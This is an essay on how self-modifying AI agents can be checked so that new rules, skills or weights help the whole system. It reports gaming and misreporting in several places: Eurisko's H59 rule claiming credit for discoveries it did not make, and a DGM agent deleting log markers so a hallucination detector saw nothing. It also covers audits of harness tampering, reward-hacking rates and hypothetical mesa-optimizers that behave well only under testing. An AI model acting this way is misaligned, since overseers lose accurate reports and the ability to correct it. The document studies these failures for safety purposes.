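# How an AI system can check that a new component helps the whole system

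## What it means to vet a new component

Some AI systems can change themselves. Most of them are agents, programs in which a language model plans and then acts through tools, for example by running code, searching files or sending messages. An agent may write a new rule into its own instructions after a failure, install a skill that a stranger published, or switch to newly trained weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. There is some reason to think each change useful. Vetting means finding out whether the whole system works better with the change than without it, ideally before anyone relies on the result.

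A *component* is any part that a system can add or replace: a rule, skill, tool, memory, code module, set of weights, or adapter (a small set of extra weights that sits on top of a model's own). The *incumbent* is the system before the change, and the *candidate* is the same system with the change. The *gate* is the procedure that accepts or rejects the candidate. An accepted candidate becomes the new incumbent or, if the system is an agent, the old agent's *successor*. The gate always compares two whole systems, because a rule or skill does nothing by itself.

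Vetting a new component involves two kinds of score. The *global goal* is the whole system's purpose, written as a utility or a score over all its work. A *local measure* is a narrower score that people or the system use to propose, credit or reward a component. A component's *marginal contribution* is the system's score with the component minus its score without it, with everything else unchanged.

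*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a working system for vetting changes to a research agent. The agent keeps its prompts, procedures and skills in editable files. A second agent reads records of recent runs, looks for weaknesses and proposes one bounded edit, with a note giving the evidence, the root cause and the failures that the edit should fix. A fixed program, the kernel, checks that the edit touches at most 12 files and leaves the kernel's own files alone. It then runs the edited version on two sets of tasks, one of which is not used in the search for improvements. The kernel accepts the edit only if neither score drops by more than 0.03, a margin for noise, and the cost stays within 1.5 times the current version's. This condition alone does not require an improvement.

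The same system also has a local measure for new tools. When an agent asks for one, a subagent writes it along with some tests, and the kernel re-runs those tests before the agent may use the tool. If they pass, the tool does what the subagent intended. The main gate still has to determine whether the tool improves the agent's research, which is a much larger claim.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent does three kinds of task, and its owners care about them equally. Someone adds a module for writing database queries.

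| Kind of task | Incumbent | Candidate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Answering questions about code | 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.04 |
| Writing database queries | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Average | 0.700 | 0.697 | −0.003 |

The module gains 0.15 on its own task, a quarter more than the incumbent. But the average falls from 0.700 to about 0.697, so the module's marginal contribution is slightly negative. Whoever built it and tested it on database queries would accurately report a success.

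That verdict could easily change, though. If database queries made up 35% of the work and the other two kinds split the rest, the candidate would score slightly better overall. A gate that checked only the average and tolerated a drop of 0.03 would accept the module with either mix of tasks. And if the module does damage only because it is active during the other tasks, the agent could load it for queries alone and score 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75, an average of 0.75. So besides the average, a gate needs the change in score on each task and a measure of how much each task matters.

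Real changes also have mixed effects. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent that acts in rooms found and tuned an edit to itself on practice tasks, and the researchers then tested it on tasks it had never practised. The edited agent completed 45.2% of them, up from 41.6%, a gain of 3.6 points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.2). It completed 60% of the tasks more often than before and 29% less often. Some of those declines are probably due to chance, since each agent attempted each task only 48 times. Still, an owner who cared mainly about a task that got worse would have reason to refuse the edit, even though it raised the average.

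A component can fail the whole in three ways:

- It can capture credit, so that its own recorded worth rises while the system performs no better.
- It can damage other functions, as the query module damages bug fixing; this is *collateral regression*.
- It can carry behaviour that the tests never triggered and that appears only in use.

A *false acceptance* occurs when a gate adopts a change that harms the system or does not improve it. Testing on a wider range of tasks is a good defence against collateral regression but a much weaker one against hidden behaviour, because whoever plants that behaviour can pick a trigger that the tests are unlikely to contain.

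### Written or acquired, text or weights

How to vet a component depends partly on where it came from. If the system wrote the component itself, there is usually a record of the runs that prompted it, the stated reason for it, and what it was predicted to fix. *Infinity Machine* checks each prediction against the results, task by task, and uses a proposer less often if its predictions keep failing. The main worry with such changes is unintentional error. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on gates for agents that edit their own skill documents, reports that the standard gate commits edits that were "lucky rather than better", meaning that they scored well on the validation tasks by chance and the gain did not carry over to new ones.

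An acquired component often arrives without that trail. Its author built it for some other system or for a benchmark, wrote the tests that come with it, and may have had motives that the new owner would not share.

Vetting also depends on what the component is made of. People can read an instruction or a tool's code, compare it line by line with the old version and restore the old version. They can't read a change to weights this way, and such a change can shift behaviour on every task at once. Many designers therefore allow changes to instructions and tool code but forbid changes to weights. *EvoAgent* (2026), for instance, describes a system that may change a user's profile, its long-term memory and its skills, but not the model's weights or the code of its tools. Each part has its own process for changes. The agent may record in the profile what the user states outright, but the user must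 first confirm any correction that the agent infers from repeated evidence, and no agent writes a skill directly.

That boundary is weaker than it sounds, because skills "are not inert text," as *EvoAgent* notes. A skill can name plugins, which the system mounts as soon as it loads the skill. A few lines of text can thus change what the agent can do in a given task without any change to weights or tools.

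### Where the question came from

The hope for self-improving machines is about as old as AI research. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traces it to Alan Turing's proposal for a "child machine" that people could teach to an adult level, and to the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference. He also records half a century of failed attempts, during which the idea acquired the dismissive label "bootstrap fallacy".

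Eliezer Yudkowsky named this idea "seed AI", and the name stuck. The term appears in the contents of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) defines a seed AI as one designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He thought the AI field had been wrong to drop Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that revised its own rules of thumb. He also expected a young seed AI to be poor at understanding complicated systems, including itself, so it would have to work on small parts of itself, and its programmers would have to supply simple, clear-cut measures of performance for each part.

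Those are local measures, and in Yudkowsky's sequence of stages, a system gets beyond them very late. It first learns to rewrite code without changing what the code does. Two stages later, it can connect a specific algorithm to a simple internal measure, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind. Only at the last stage does it understand intelligence as the product of the whole system and fit a new process into that whole. This was speculation, and by his own account the AI of 2002 had not reached even the second stage. Language models have since skipped much of the sequence by learning to program from human text. But an agent that can write a clever module and cannot tell whether the module is good for it still fits his description of a system that has not reached the last stage.

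*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) uses economics to ask how a self-improving AI, one that understands its own behaviour and changes itself to do better, should divide resources among its parts. Omohundro's example is the human body. A bigger heart pumps more blood and bigger lungs take in more air, but space is limited. If a little more heart would add more to the body's overall utility than the same amount of lung, the body should give up some lung. At the best division, the last bit of space adds the same utility wherever it goes. Omohundro applies this rule to code, hardware and memories, which he considers worth keeping only if they improve later decisions.

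This is the marginal contribution as a principle of design, and it is hard to fault in theory. It assumes that a system has an explicit utility function and can work out how each part affects it. (Omohundro also argued that such a system would guard that function against change.) Present-day agents mostly have only a benchmark score and a few hundred test runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from the same decade, was even more demanding, since it had to prove that a rewrite would help before making it. Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the paper behind the talk, opens with the still unresolved question of whether such systems will continue to behave as intended "after many generations of self-improvement".

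### Why the check is hard

A component's effect depends on what surrounds it. *Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of how gates lose safeguards, cites findings that changes to an agent's harness (the program around the model that supplies its instructions and tools) can each be safe alone and unsafe together. The reverse also happens. Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution almost never produces two changes that are "together beneficial and separately harmful", because each step has to be beneficial when it occurs. A gate that tests one change at a time has the same limitation. For example, a better format for storing memories looks harmful until the code that reads them changes too, so the gate rejects it. The gate then rejects the new reading code as well, because there are no memories in the new format for it to read.

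Vetting must also cover situations that have not come up yet. Yudkowsky also noted that evolution tests a design only against situations that have already occurred. A test suite has much the same limit. Omohundro gave an example from when he was young. A male bird mistook its reflection in the bumper of the family car for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. Natural selection had tuned the bird's territorial instinct well, but in a past without shiny bumpers. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to do better by searching for such weaknesses in advance. To do that, a system has to imagine situations that its past tasks don't include.

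Later changes can also alter the value of earlier ones. An agent may delete a safeguard that makes no difference today because the current model behaves well without it. *Masked Erosion* explains that a check run with the current model will pass that deletion. The loss appears only when the model changes, long after the deletion. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued for deliberating before any self-modification, because a more efficient algorithm helps for as long as the system runs, and a subtle error in its goals does harm for just as long. Even more is at stake when a change affects how the system produces its next changes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats this as the defining feature of recursive self-improvement, and says the central challenge is verifying that a change helps later cycles without causing regression or a drift in objectives. A test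 of the next hundred tasks can easily miss these later effects.

Finally, the judge may be less capable than the candidate. Ramana Kumar, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Creighton (2019), in *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*, that people want an agent that can build another agent too capable for them to reason about its safety directly in advance, so they have to trust the first agent to do that reasoning. Kumar doubted that permitting only limited kinds of change, such as software updates, would avoid the problem. He argued that sorting safe updates from unsafe ones would take such a deep understanding of self-improvement that it would probably solve the full problem. That looks too pessimistic for small edits, since a program can easily restrict which files an agent changes, although it is harder to predict what the changed files will do.

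### The setting in 2026

Developers of AI agents now face this problem routinely. A common design keeps the model frozen and lets an agent revise a document of skills or rules that it reads as it works. According to *SAGE*, researchers have put nearly all their effort into proposing better edits and very little into deciding which ones to accept, and the standard gate let harmful regressions through with every model tested. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) lists five methods by which agents write lasting knowledge for themselves, including Reflexion and ExpeL. None of the five requires a measured test that old abilities survive before keeping a new entry. Two others, STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine, score a change before keeping it, but neither maintains a protected list of cases that used to pass. The comparison is meant to highlight the paper's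 own method, so its choice of criteria calls for some caution, though the missing checks are a plain matter of design.

AI labs face the question at a larger scale. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. That figure covers lines that reached production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude, while its leaders' looser estimate of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code. The company's prospectus for its stock market listing gives a newer figure of more than 90% of contributions in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution and that the figure rests on internal records no third party has verified. Part of the rise may come from a different way of counting.

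Claude now both writes code changes and reviews them. An automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. Looking back at past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic estimates that such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. That is useful, but Anthropic credits the code in question to its human engineers, so the estimate is only weak evidence of how well Claude catches the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

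People remain the other check, but they are running short of time. Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. According to an amended version of the prospectus, covered in Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic does not expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build successive frontier models on its own, without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

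## How a component can look useful without helping the system

One of the earliest recorded cases comes from Eurisko, a learning program that Douglas Lenat began in 1976. Eurisko looked for new concepts in fields such as mathematics and circuit design, and also for new heuristics, which are rules of thumb for making further discoveries. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a heuristic whose value rating rose almost to the maximum even though it discovered nothing.

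### Eurisko and heuristic H59

Eurisko stored its knowledge in units, each a set of named slots. Heuristics were also units, so the program could examine, change and rate them with the same methods it used on numbers or warships. A slot called Worth held a value between 0 and 1000. Another, called MyCreator, held the name of the unit's creator, which was either the person who typed it in or the heuristic that produced it.

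Worth often changed for good reasons. In 1981 Eurisko designed a fleet for a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game, and tested its designs in simulated battles. The energy gun started with a Worth of 500. Ships could carry enough armour to be safe from energy guns, so ships armed with them kept losing in the simulations, and the gun's Worth fell to 100. A separate number, MyWorth, recorded how useful the unit representing the gun had been to Eurisko, for example how little computer time it had wasted. The gun's MyWorth fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time comparing the gun with other weapons without benefit.

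These ratings affected what the program did next. When several rules suited a task, a higher Worth counted in a rule's favour.

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, and it soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see why the rule was so good. Close monitoring showed that whenever a new conjecture with a high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In Johnson's slightly different account, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), the rule searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its name in their MyCreator slots. Johnson had interviewed Lenat, so his account is probably not independent confirmation, but in both versions the rule got its high Worth by adding its name to valuable discoveries.

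The credit must have travelled roughly like this:

1. A rule produces a conjecture, and Eurisko writes the rule's name into the conjecture's record.
2. The conjecture turns out well and gets a high Worth.
3. Eurisko raises the Worth of every rule that the record names, on the assumption that those rules made the discovery.
4. H59 finds the successful conjecture and adds its own name to the record.
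5. H59 gains Worth, which gives it priority over other rules, so it runs more often and signs more conjectures.

Everything up to step 3 is sensible if a rule can get into the record only by making a discovery. But Eurisko assigned credit from a record that H59 itself could write to, which allowed credit capture. Eurisko would have had the same conjectures without H59, so the rule's marginal contribution was zero, or slightly negative if we count the computer time.

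Re-running the search without H59 would have shown that the rule wasn't helping. But Eurisko used 1,300 hours of computer time on the Traveller fleets alone, so a re-run for each rule would have taken far too long. Eurisko instead kept a running tally of each rule's credit, which needed much less computation. Designers today are tempted to do the same for the same reason.

Eurisko did catch some useless rules by itself. It once generalised a heuristic called H12 by changing an AND to an OR in the condition for when the rule might be relevant. The new version met that condition much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before, and it was no faster. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new rules against making that sort of change. It could detect that the increase was misleading because it had other figures that the change had not affected. H59, by contrast, altered the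 record on which its own rating depended.

Luck helped on another occasion, during an experiment that Lenat calls ill-advised. Eurisko produced a heuristic stating that all machine-made heuristics were bad and should be deleted. This heuristic was itself machine-made and happened to be among the first that Eurisko deleted.

Rules like H59 were hard to stop because they had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguards. Lenat finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify, an early protected evaluator. He also reviewed the results himself during the Traveller work, after about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the tournament win.

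### Four ways for a measure to fail

H59 illustrates Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. For example, a local measure may track usefulness quite well until a system starts using it to choose components. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind the law, and these need different remedies.

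*Regressional* Goodhart is a matter of noise. Suppose an agent drafts 20 new skills whose true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a short test adds random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If both follow the normal bell curve, the best-looking of the 20 will show a gain of about 4.2 points on average. Its true gain will average only about 0.8. No single measurement is biased. The bias comes from picking the highest. A Bayesian estimate corrects for it by shrinking the measured gain according to how much of the spread is real:

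expected true gain = measured gain × (variance of true effects) ÷ (variance of true effects + variance of test error)

Here the factor is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. The correction prevents disappointment, but it doesn't find a better skill if all 20 candidates took the same test, because shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. It also requires a reasonable estimate of how much the candidates really differ, which a new system may not have.

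*Extremal* Goodhart happens when a measure works over the ordinary range but fails at the extremes, where a strong search ends up. Eurisko's ships are an example. Most players designed fleets by analogy with real warfare, and a computer model made by the game's designers favoured about 20 huge ships. Eurisko had no such preconceptions. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admitted that the program had found loopholes in the rules rather than truths about naval design. That was fine for winning the tournament, but a navy that chose its ships' parts by the same simulation would have wasted its money.

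One proposed remedy is to optimise the measure less hard. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a distribution of options that is trustworthy on average, such as the skills that experienced engineers tend to write. It ranks the options by the measure and picks at random from the top fraction *f*, instead of taking the best one. If the measure's average error over the whole distribution is *c*, it will overrate the pick by at most *c*/*f* on average, since at worst all of the error is in that top fraction. With an average error of 0.5 points, the expected overrating is at most 5 points when choosing from the top 10%, and at most 50 points when choosing from the top 1%. Someone still has to supply the trusted distribution, and a self-modifying agent has no special reason to keep this restraint when it builds its successor.

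*Causal* Goodhart is mistaking correlation for cause. Suppose an agent has succeeded more often in runs where it loaded a certain planning skill. But it may have loaded the skill mainly for clear requests, which are easier. In that case, loading it every time would not raise the success rate. To find out whether the skill helps, the gate, not the agent, has to choose which runs get it. H59 is mostly an example of causal Goodhart. Before H59, a name in the record was good evidence of a discovery, but writing a name there did not cause one.

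In *adversarial* Goodhart, something exploits the measure. For example, the author of a downloadable skill who can read the gate's tests can write the skill to pass them. This can also happen without an author, because a large enough space of programs contains some that exploit the measure, and a search guided by that measure will tend to find them. The heuristic H59 also exploited its measure. Johnson wrote that it had "in effect" learned to cheat, and the qualification matters because H59 was a short piece of Lisp code with no aims. A designer who guards only against bad intentions would not have looked for it.

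The four tend to appear in this order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. So a gate that works well with a weak proposer may fail when a better model becomes the proposer, even if the gate is unchanged.

### Agents that edit their own code

About forty years after H59, much the same flaw turned up in a coding agent. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, describes DGM, a system that drops the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required and tests its changes instead. DGM keeps an archive of coding agents and in each round picks parents from it, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Each parent edits its own code, including its prompts, workflow and tools, to produce a child. DGM runs the child on coding tasks and archives it if it still works as a coding agent. Mediocre children may stay because they could lead to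 better agents several generations later. Agents cannot edit the search process, which maintains the archive and picks the parents.

In one experiment, researchers tried to make agents hallucinate less about their tools, for instance by claiming to have run tests they had never run. The researchers' detector relied on markers in the agents' logs. One agent raised its score by removing the markers, so the detector no longer reported any hallucinations.

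The agent did this without touching DGM's selection process. It changed only its own code, which produced the log that the detector read. This seriously limits the kind of remedy that Lenat adopted, because protected code can still depend on a record that unprotected code writes. A designer has to trace each of the gate's inputs to its source and check whether the candidate can alter it along the way.

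Another weakness of DGM's scores is that they measure how well an agent codes now, although a parent's role in the search is to produce good descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a later design intended to correct this. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole clade, which is the agent and its descendants. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own scaffolding, mainly its tools, while working on a task. A gate that runs only between generations would check such changes too late.

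*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to search the published records of five self-improving systems for edits like the removal of the markers. In its introductory example, two lines of a large and mostly harmless change to an agent's harness overwrite the measured accuracy with a fixed 1.0 before saving it. The paper labels each case of tampering by the operation it affects (executing, evaluating, selecting, recording, or passing material on to later rounds) and by which of seven obligations it breaks, one of which is to credit each item to its true producer. In this scheme, H59 would be a failure of recording and attribution.

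To test how reliable an automated auditor was, Wang and colleagues planted edits in real harness changes. They paired each tampering edit with a harmless one in the same place and with the same apparent purpose, so an auditor could not succeed just by recognising the style of planted code. GPT 5.6 Luna, the model they then used on the real records, found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. GPT 5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the tampering, but it wrongly flagged more harmless edits and cost about 30 times as much to run.

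| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

The 63% figure for DGM is the share of iterations flagged for tampering, which is deliberately defined without regard to intent or whether the edit benefited the agent. A mislabelled record counts as well as a faked score, so the figure should not be read as a rate of cheating. The 6.3% false-alarm rate also applies only to single planted edits. A real change may contain dozens of edits, each of which gives the auditor another chance to raise a false alarm. But Luna missed a quarter of the planted cases, so it probably missed some real ones too. The evidence seems stronger that such edits occurred in all five systems and often persisted in the ancestry of the best agent,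 which would mean that selection did not reliably remove them.

A more direct test compares the score an agent can see with one it can't. An appendix to *SpecBench* (2026) describes such a study of three frontier models over thousands of runs. The agents improved code against public tests, and the researchers then scored the code on held-out tasks. In 73.8% of the optimisations of GPU kernels (small programs for graphics chips) and 46.8% of those in algorithm design, the public score rose but the held-out score did not. The appendix calls all of this reward hacking, which seems too strong. Some of the gains may have been noise or ordinary overfitting, which is regressional rather than adversarial Goodhart, but the owner still gets a change that only appears to help.

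Self-improvement doesn't always make the problem worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote a research agent's harness and used a numeric grade to choose which versions to keep. Selecting this way can clearly favor versions that inflate the grade. The researchers then measured reward hacking on kernel tasks, which had not been used in the selection. The starting agent reward hacked on 55% of 38 test cases, a later version on 39%, and a still later one on 32%. An agent designed by people did so on 39%.

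The drop from about 21 cases with the first agent to about 12 with the last is encouraging, though the researchers could not tell which rewrites caused it. The last agent's lead over the human design is only about three cases and could easily be luck. The drop is still some evidence that selecting agents by a score doesn't have to produce agents that game scores. The result probably depends a good deal on how easily the score can be gamed, and on whether honest improvements are easier to find than ways to game it.

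### Parts with goals of their own

H59 and the edit that removed the markers were simple bits of code that happened to score well. Many agents now delegate work to subagents, which plan and choose actions themselves. In a series for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski discuss what can go wrong when a part pursues a goal. They use the term *subsystem alignment* for the problem of making sure that an agent's parts do not work against each other.

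Garrabrant and Demski's toy example is an agent with two parts. One tries to form accurate beliefs, and the other acts and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable, it can make its performance look good to itself by fooling the part that forms the beliefs. Garrabrant and Demski concede that nobody would build exactly this agent, but they use it to argue that a design should not depend on its parts being equally strong, or on the whole system always being able to outsmart a part. A gate's test that works on a weak component may therefore fail on a stronger one.

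Designers may give an agent's parts different goals, mostly because large tasks have to be broken up. For example, an agent that builds houses might give the stairs to a sub-agent. If that sub-agent cares only about stairs, it could spend the whole timber budget on a staircase that blocks the kitchen door and still do very well by its own measure. Garrabrant and Demski say that the sub-agent should care about stairs only in the context of a house. But giving the sub-agent the full goal of building a good house would make it a second house-builder, and dividing the task would save no work.

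A component gets a simplified goal, and someone has to check its work. The difficulty is getting the component to do its job rather than convince the rest of the system that it is doing it. For example, the tool-making subagent in *Infinity Machine* writes the tests for its own tools, so it could write easy ones if its only goal were to pass.

Search can also produce goals that nobody intended. When people don't know how to solve a problem, they often search a large space of possible programs for one that does well, as they do when they train a neural network. If the space is rich enough, the program they find may itself be an optimiser, which searches for ways to score highly on some objective. Evan Hubinger and colleagues call such a program a *mesa-optimizer*, and the search that found it the *base optimizer*. A mesa-optimizer's objective has to serve the base objective in the cases that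 the search checks, because otherwise the search would have rejected the program. But the two objectives will probably differ, because repeating the whole original search inside the program would gain nothing. For example, an optimiser selected for making pizza may end up valuing kneading dough.

Evolution selected organisms for reproduction, but they came to want many other things, and people who understand evolution sometimes deliberately avoid reproducing. A component can likewise pursue a different goal from the one it was selected for. The difference may not show during testing and may matter only when conditions change. At worst, a mesa-optimizer (a learned component that pursues its own objective) could recognise the test, perform well just to be kept, and stop once it was in use.

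Garrabrant and Demski use a small mathematical puzzle to show how little a clean record proves about a program that nobody can read. Suppose a system needs a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be catastrophic. Some programs of length *L* print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain that a given program isn't one of these, an observer would have to watch it for as long as the slowest of them takes to print its first 0. That time is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster with *L* than any function a computer can calculate. Very short programs are therefore easier to trust, but this advantage disappears quickly as length increases. This is a worst case, and few components are totally unreadable, but it shows that testing alone can't make anyone certain about an arbitrary program.

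### Would limited tasks solve it?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the stairs example assumes a part has a long-term goal that it will pursue by any means. A designer could instead give the part limited time, a restricted set of actions, or only the normal ways of doing its job. Shah said, for example, that when he writes a post, he just tries to make it good and hardly thinks about his wider aims, yet he doesn't polish every sentence for ever. He also said the toy agent's belief-forming part is easy to fool mainly because it can't see what the agent does. Letting it observe the agent's actions would be the easiest way to expose the deception.

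One reply was that a restricted objective may not produce a restricted part. A realistic designer would ask the belief-forming part for something modest, such as a map more accurate than any small variation of it. But a search for programs that meet this request could still find one that tries to make the map match the world by any means, because the two look alike at small scales. At the extreme, such a program might make the world more predictable instead of improving the map. The same person thought this scenario rather unrealistic, and expected a badly chosen part to go off in some random direction instead of skilfully pursuing what the programmers had asked for.

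Another participant, a professional builder of machine-learning models, supported restrictions based on his experience. One of his models could only choose which items from a list to show a user. He argued that even a superhuman intelligence in its place could do little harm through so narrow a channel. Someone replied that a narrow channel doesn't remove the underlying mismatch in objectives. If a designer can't give a component the full objective, the component may work towards the wrong thing however intelligent it is.

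Both views seem right because they concern different failures. Restrictions limit how much damage a component can do, and for many present-day components that may be enough safety. But they don't make the component useful. A model that can only choose items from a list can still choose badly, or choose whatever raises clicks while users grow less satisfied, so a gate would still have to measure its marginal contribution to the system. Some jobs also need broad access. A coding agent that could not edit files would be very safe, but too limited to be worth using.

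### The price of keeping control

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, raised the question of whether a sufficiently capable mind could keep its parts working toward its goals in *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, and discussed it with the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. A VNM-agent, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, has a fixed utility function and always takes the option with the highest expected utility. Salamon doubted that every smart mind must come to resemble one. She knew of no mathematics that explained how such an agent would hold together and avoid "mind cancers", in which new goals take over parts of its processor.

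Byrnes considered it self-evident that, other things being equal, agents that care only about the distant future will affect it more than agents with mixed concerns. He also argued that a mind is unlikely to change itself to stop caring about something, because it mostly plans its self-modifications, and a plan to drop a goal scores badly by its current goals.

Salamon answered with a case in which a single-minded agent would deliberately create parts that don't share its goal. The agent wants only to map one branch of mathematics. Progress there may depend on discoveries in other branches, so it creates researchers to explore them. It could keep them to its one purpose by supervising them constantly, but that would take resources. It might get further with researchers who love mathematics in general and work largely unsupervised.

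The example rests on two assumptions that Salamon thinks people make when they apply the theory to real minds. The first is that a decision-maker can choose whatever it likes without risking control of its own hardware, but rulers who make unpopular choices may lose office. The second is that keeping control takes no resources, but companies that hire brilliant young scientists often need a good deal of expensive management to keep them from disrupting the company's goals.

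Byrnes thought such limits would probably matter less for powerful AI than for people, because an AI could modify itself in ways that people can't. No drug, for example, gives a human perfect control of their attention. Salamon replied, without much confidence, that even a mind with great powers of self-modification would face tradeoffs in getting this control. Some limits are mathematical. Checking a proof may remain easier than finding one, for instance. Thinking is worthwhile because it turns up things the thinker didn't expect, so a mind would have to foresee a lot about its own discoveries to guarantee that none of them would disrupt its goals. Salamon was unsure whether it could do that without giving up more than the guarantee was worth.

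The disagreement is partly about which changes to worry about. Byrnes's argument covers changes that a mind plans and evaluates in advance, as when an agent considers whether a new module would serve its present goals. It hardly covers changes that arrive inside something else, such as a lesson stored in memory or a subagent that has slowly acquired its own habits. Salamon is mainly concerned with these. She offers analogies and no proof, but her example of the mathematicians is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on any mistake. In the example, a mind knows that its researchers have other interests and accepts this because using them is the most efficient way to get its mathematics done.

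## Which goals judge a change, and who may alter them

Byrnes's point that a plan to drop a goal scores badly by an agent's current goals is close to an argument Omohundro made in 2008. Later versions of the agent will have to do much of the work towards its current goals. They are more likely to succeed if they still have those goals, so the agent has a reason to keep them. Omohundro concluded that goal preservation would be a basic drive of any sufficiently intelligent system.

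An agent with this drive would be useful for screening its own new components, at least for their effect on its goals, because it would reject any that would make its later self pursue different ones. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument mathematically and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

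### Three agents and one choice

At each step in this model, an agent acts in the world and also chooses either the policy that will select its next action or the utility function which that policy will serve. A policy is a rule that turns the whole history so far into an action. Utility ranges from 0 to 1 at each step, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less.

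- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions, whatever it has changed about itself.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and foresees that a changed self will act differently.

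Let h_k be the history up to step k. From the present step t onwards, the hedonistic agent adds up γ^(k−t) × u_(k+1)(h_k), while the ignorant and realistic agents add up γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k). Each agent maximises the expected value of its sum, but only the realistic agent calculates that expectation using the policies that will actually choose its future actions.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward it receives, which depends on making legal moves and winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 in every situation.

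To illustrate what each agent would do, suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent averages a utility of 0.6 per step while it cares about chess and 0.1 once it doesn't. With γ = 0.9, a steady utility of *x* per step is worth 10*x* in total. The agent can enter the command in the same step as a normal move.

| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
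| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent counts 1 for every step after the change. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as well as before, so the command seems to make no difference. The realistic agent gets 0.6 for its present move but expects only 0.1 per step after that, from a successor with no interest in chess.

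After making the change, the hedonistic agent may care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. It may also not care whether anyone shuts it down. The ignorant agent has no desire for the change but also no reason to avoid it, so it could damage itself by accident.

Gates can fail in the same ways. A gate that lets a candidate report its own score is hedonistic, and would accept the harness edit that overwrites measured accuracy with 1.0. A gate that tests a module alone, on the assumption that the rest of the agent will work as before, is a bit like the ignorant agent. To be realistic, a gate has to run the whole candidate and score it by the incumbent's measure.

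### What the theorem proves

Everitt and colleagues prove that realistic agents make only safe changes to their own policies, under these assumptions:

1. The agent's original utility function, and its beliefs about how the world will respond, depend on what happens in the world and not on what the agent has changed about itself.
2. The agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic way of valuing the future.
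3. The agent knows how each available change would affect its later behaviour. This one is part of the model itself.

The theorem then covers every step of the history that the agent actually produces. Whatever policy it has adopted by then, its action is worth as much by the *original* utility function as the action that its first policy would have taken:

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Here Q₁ is the realistic value of an action under the original utility function, π₁ is the first policy, and π_t is the policy at step t.

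The proof works one step at a time. Suppose some possible successor would act worse than the first policy after a certain observation. The agent gives every observation at least a small probability, so this successor has a lower expected value than no change, and an optimal agent won't choose it. The same reasoning then applies to whichever successor it chooses.

The agent may still modify itself. For instance, it may rewrite itself to run faster if it goes on acting equally well. This spares the designer from having to write a utility function that punishes bad changes and allows good ones.

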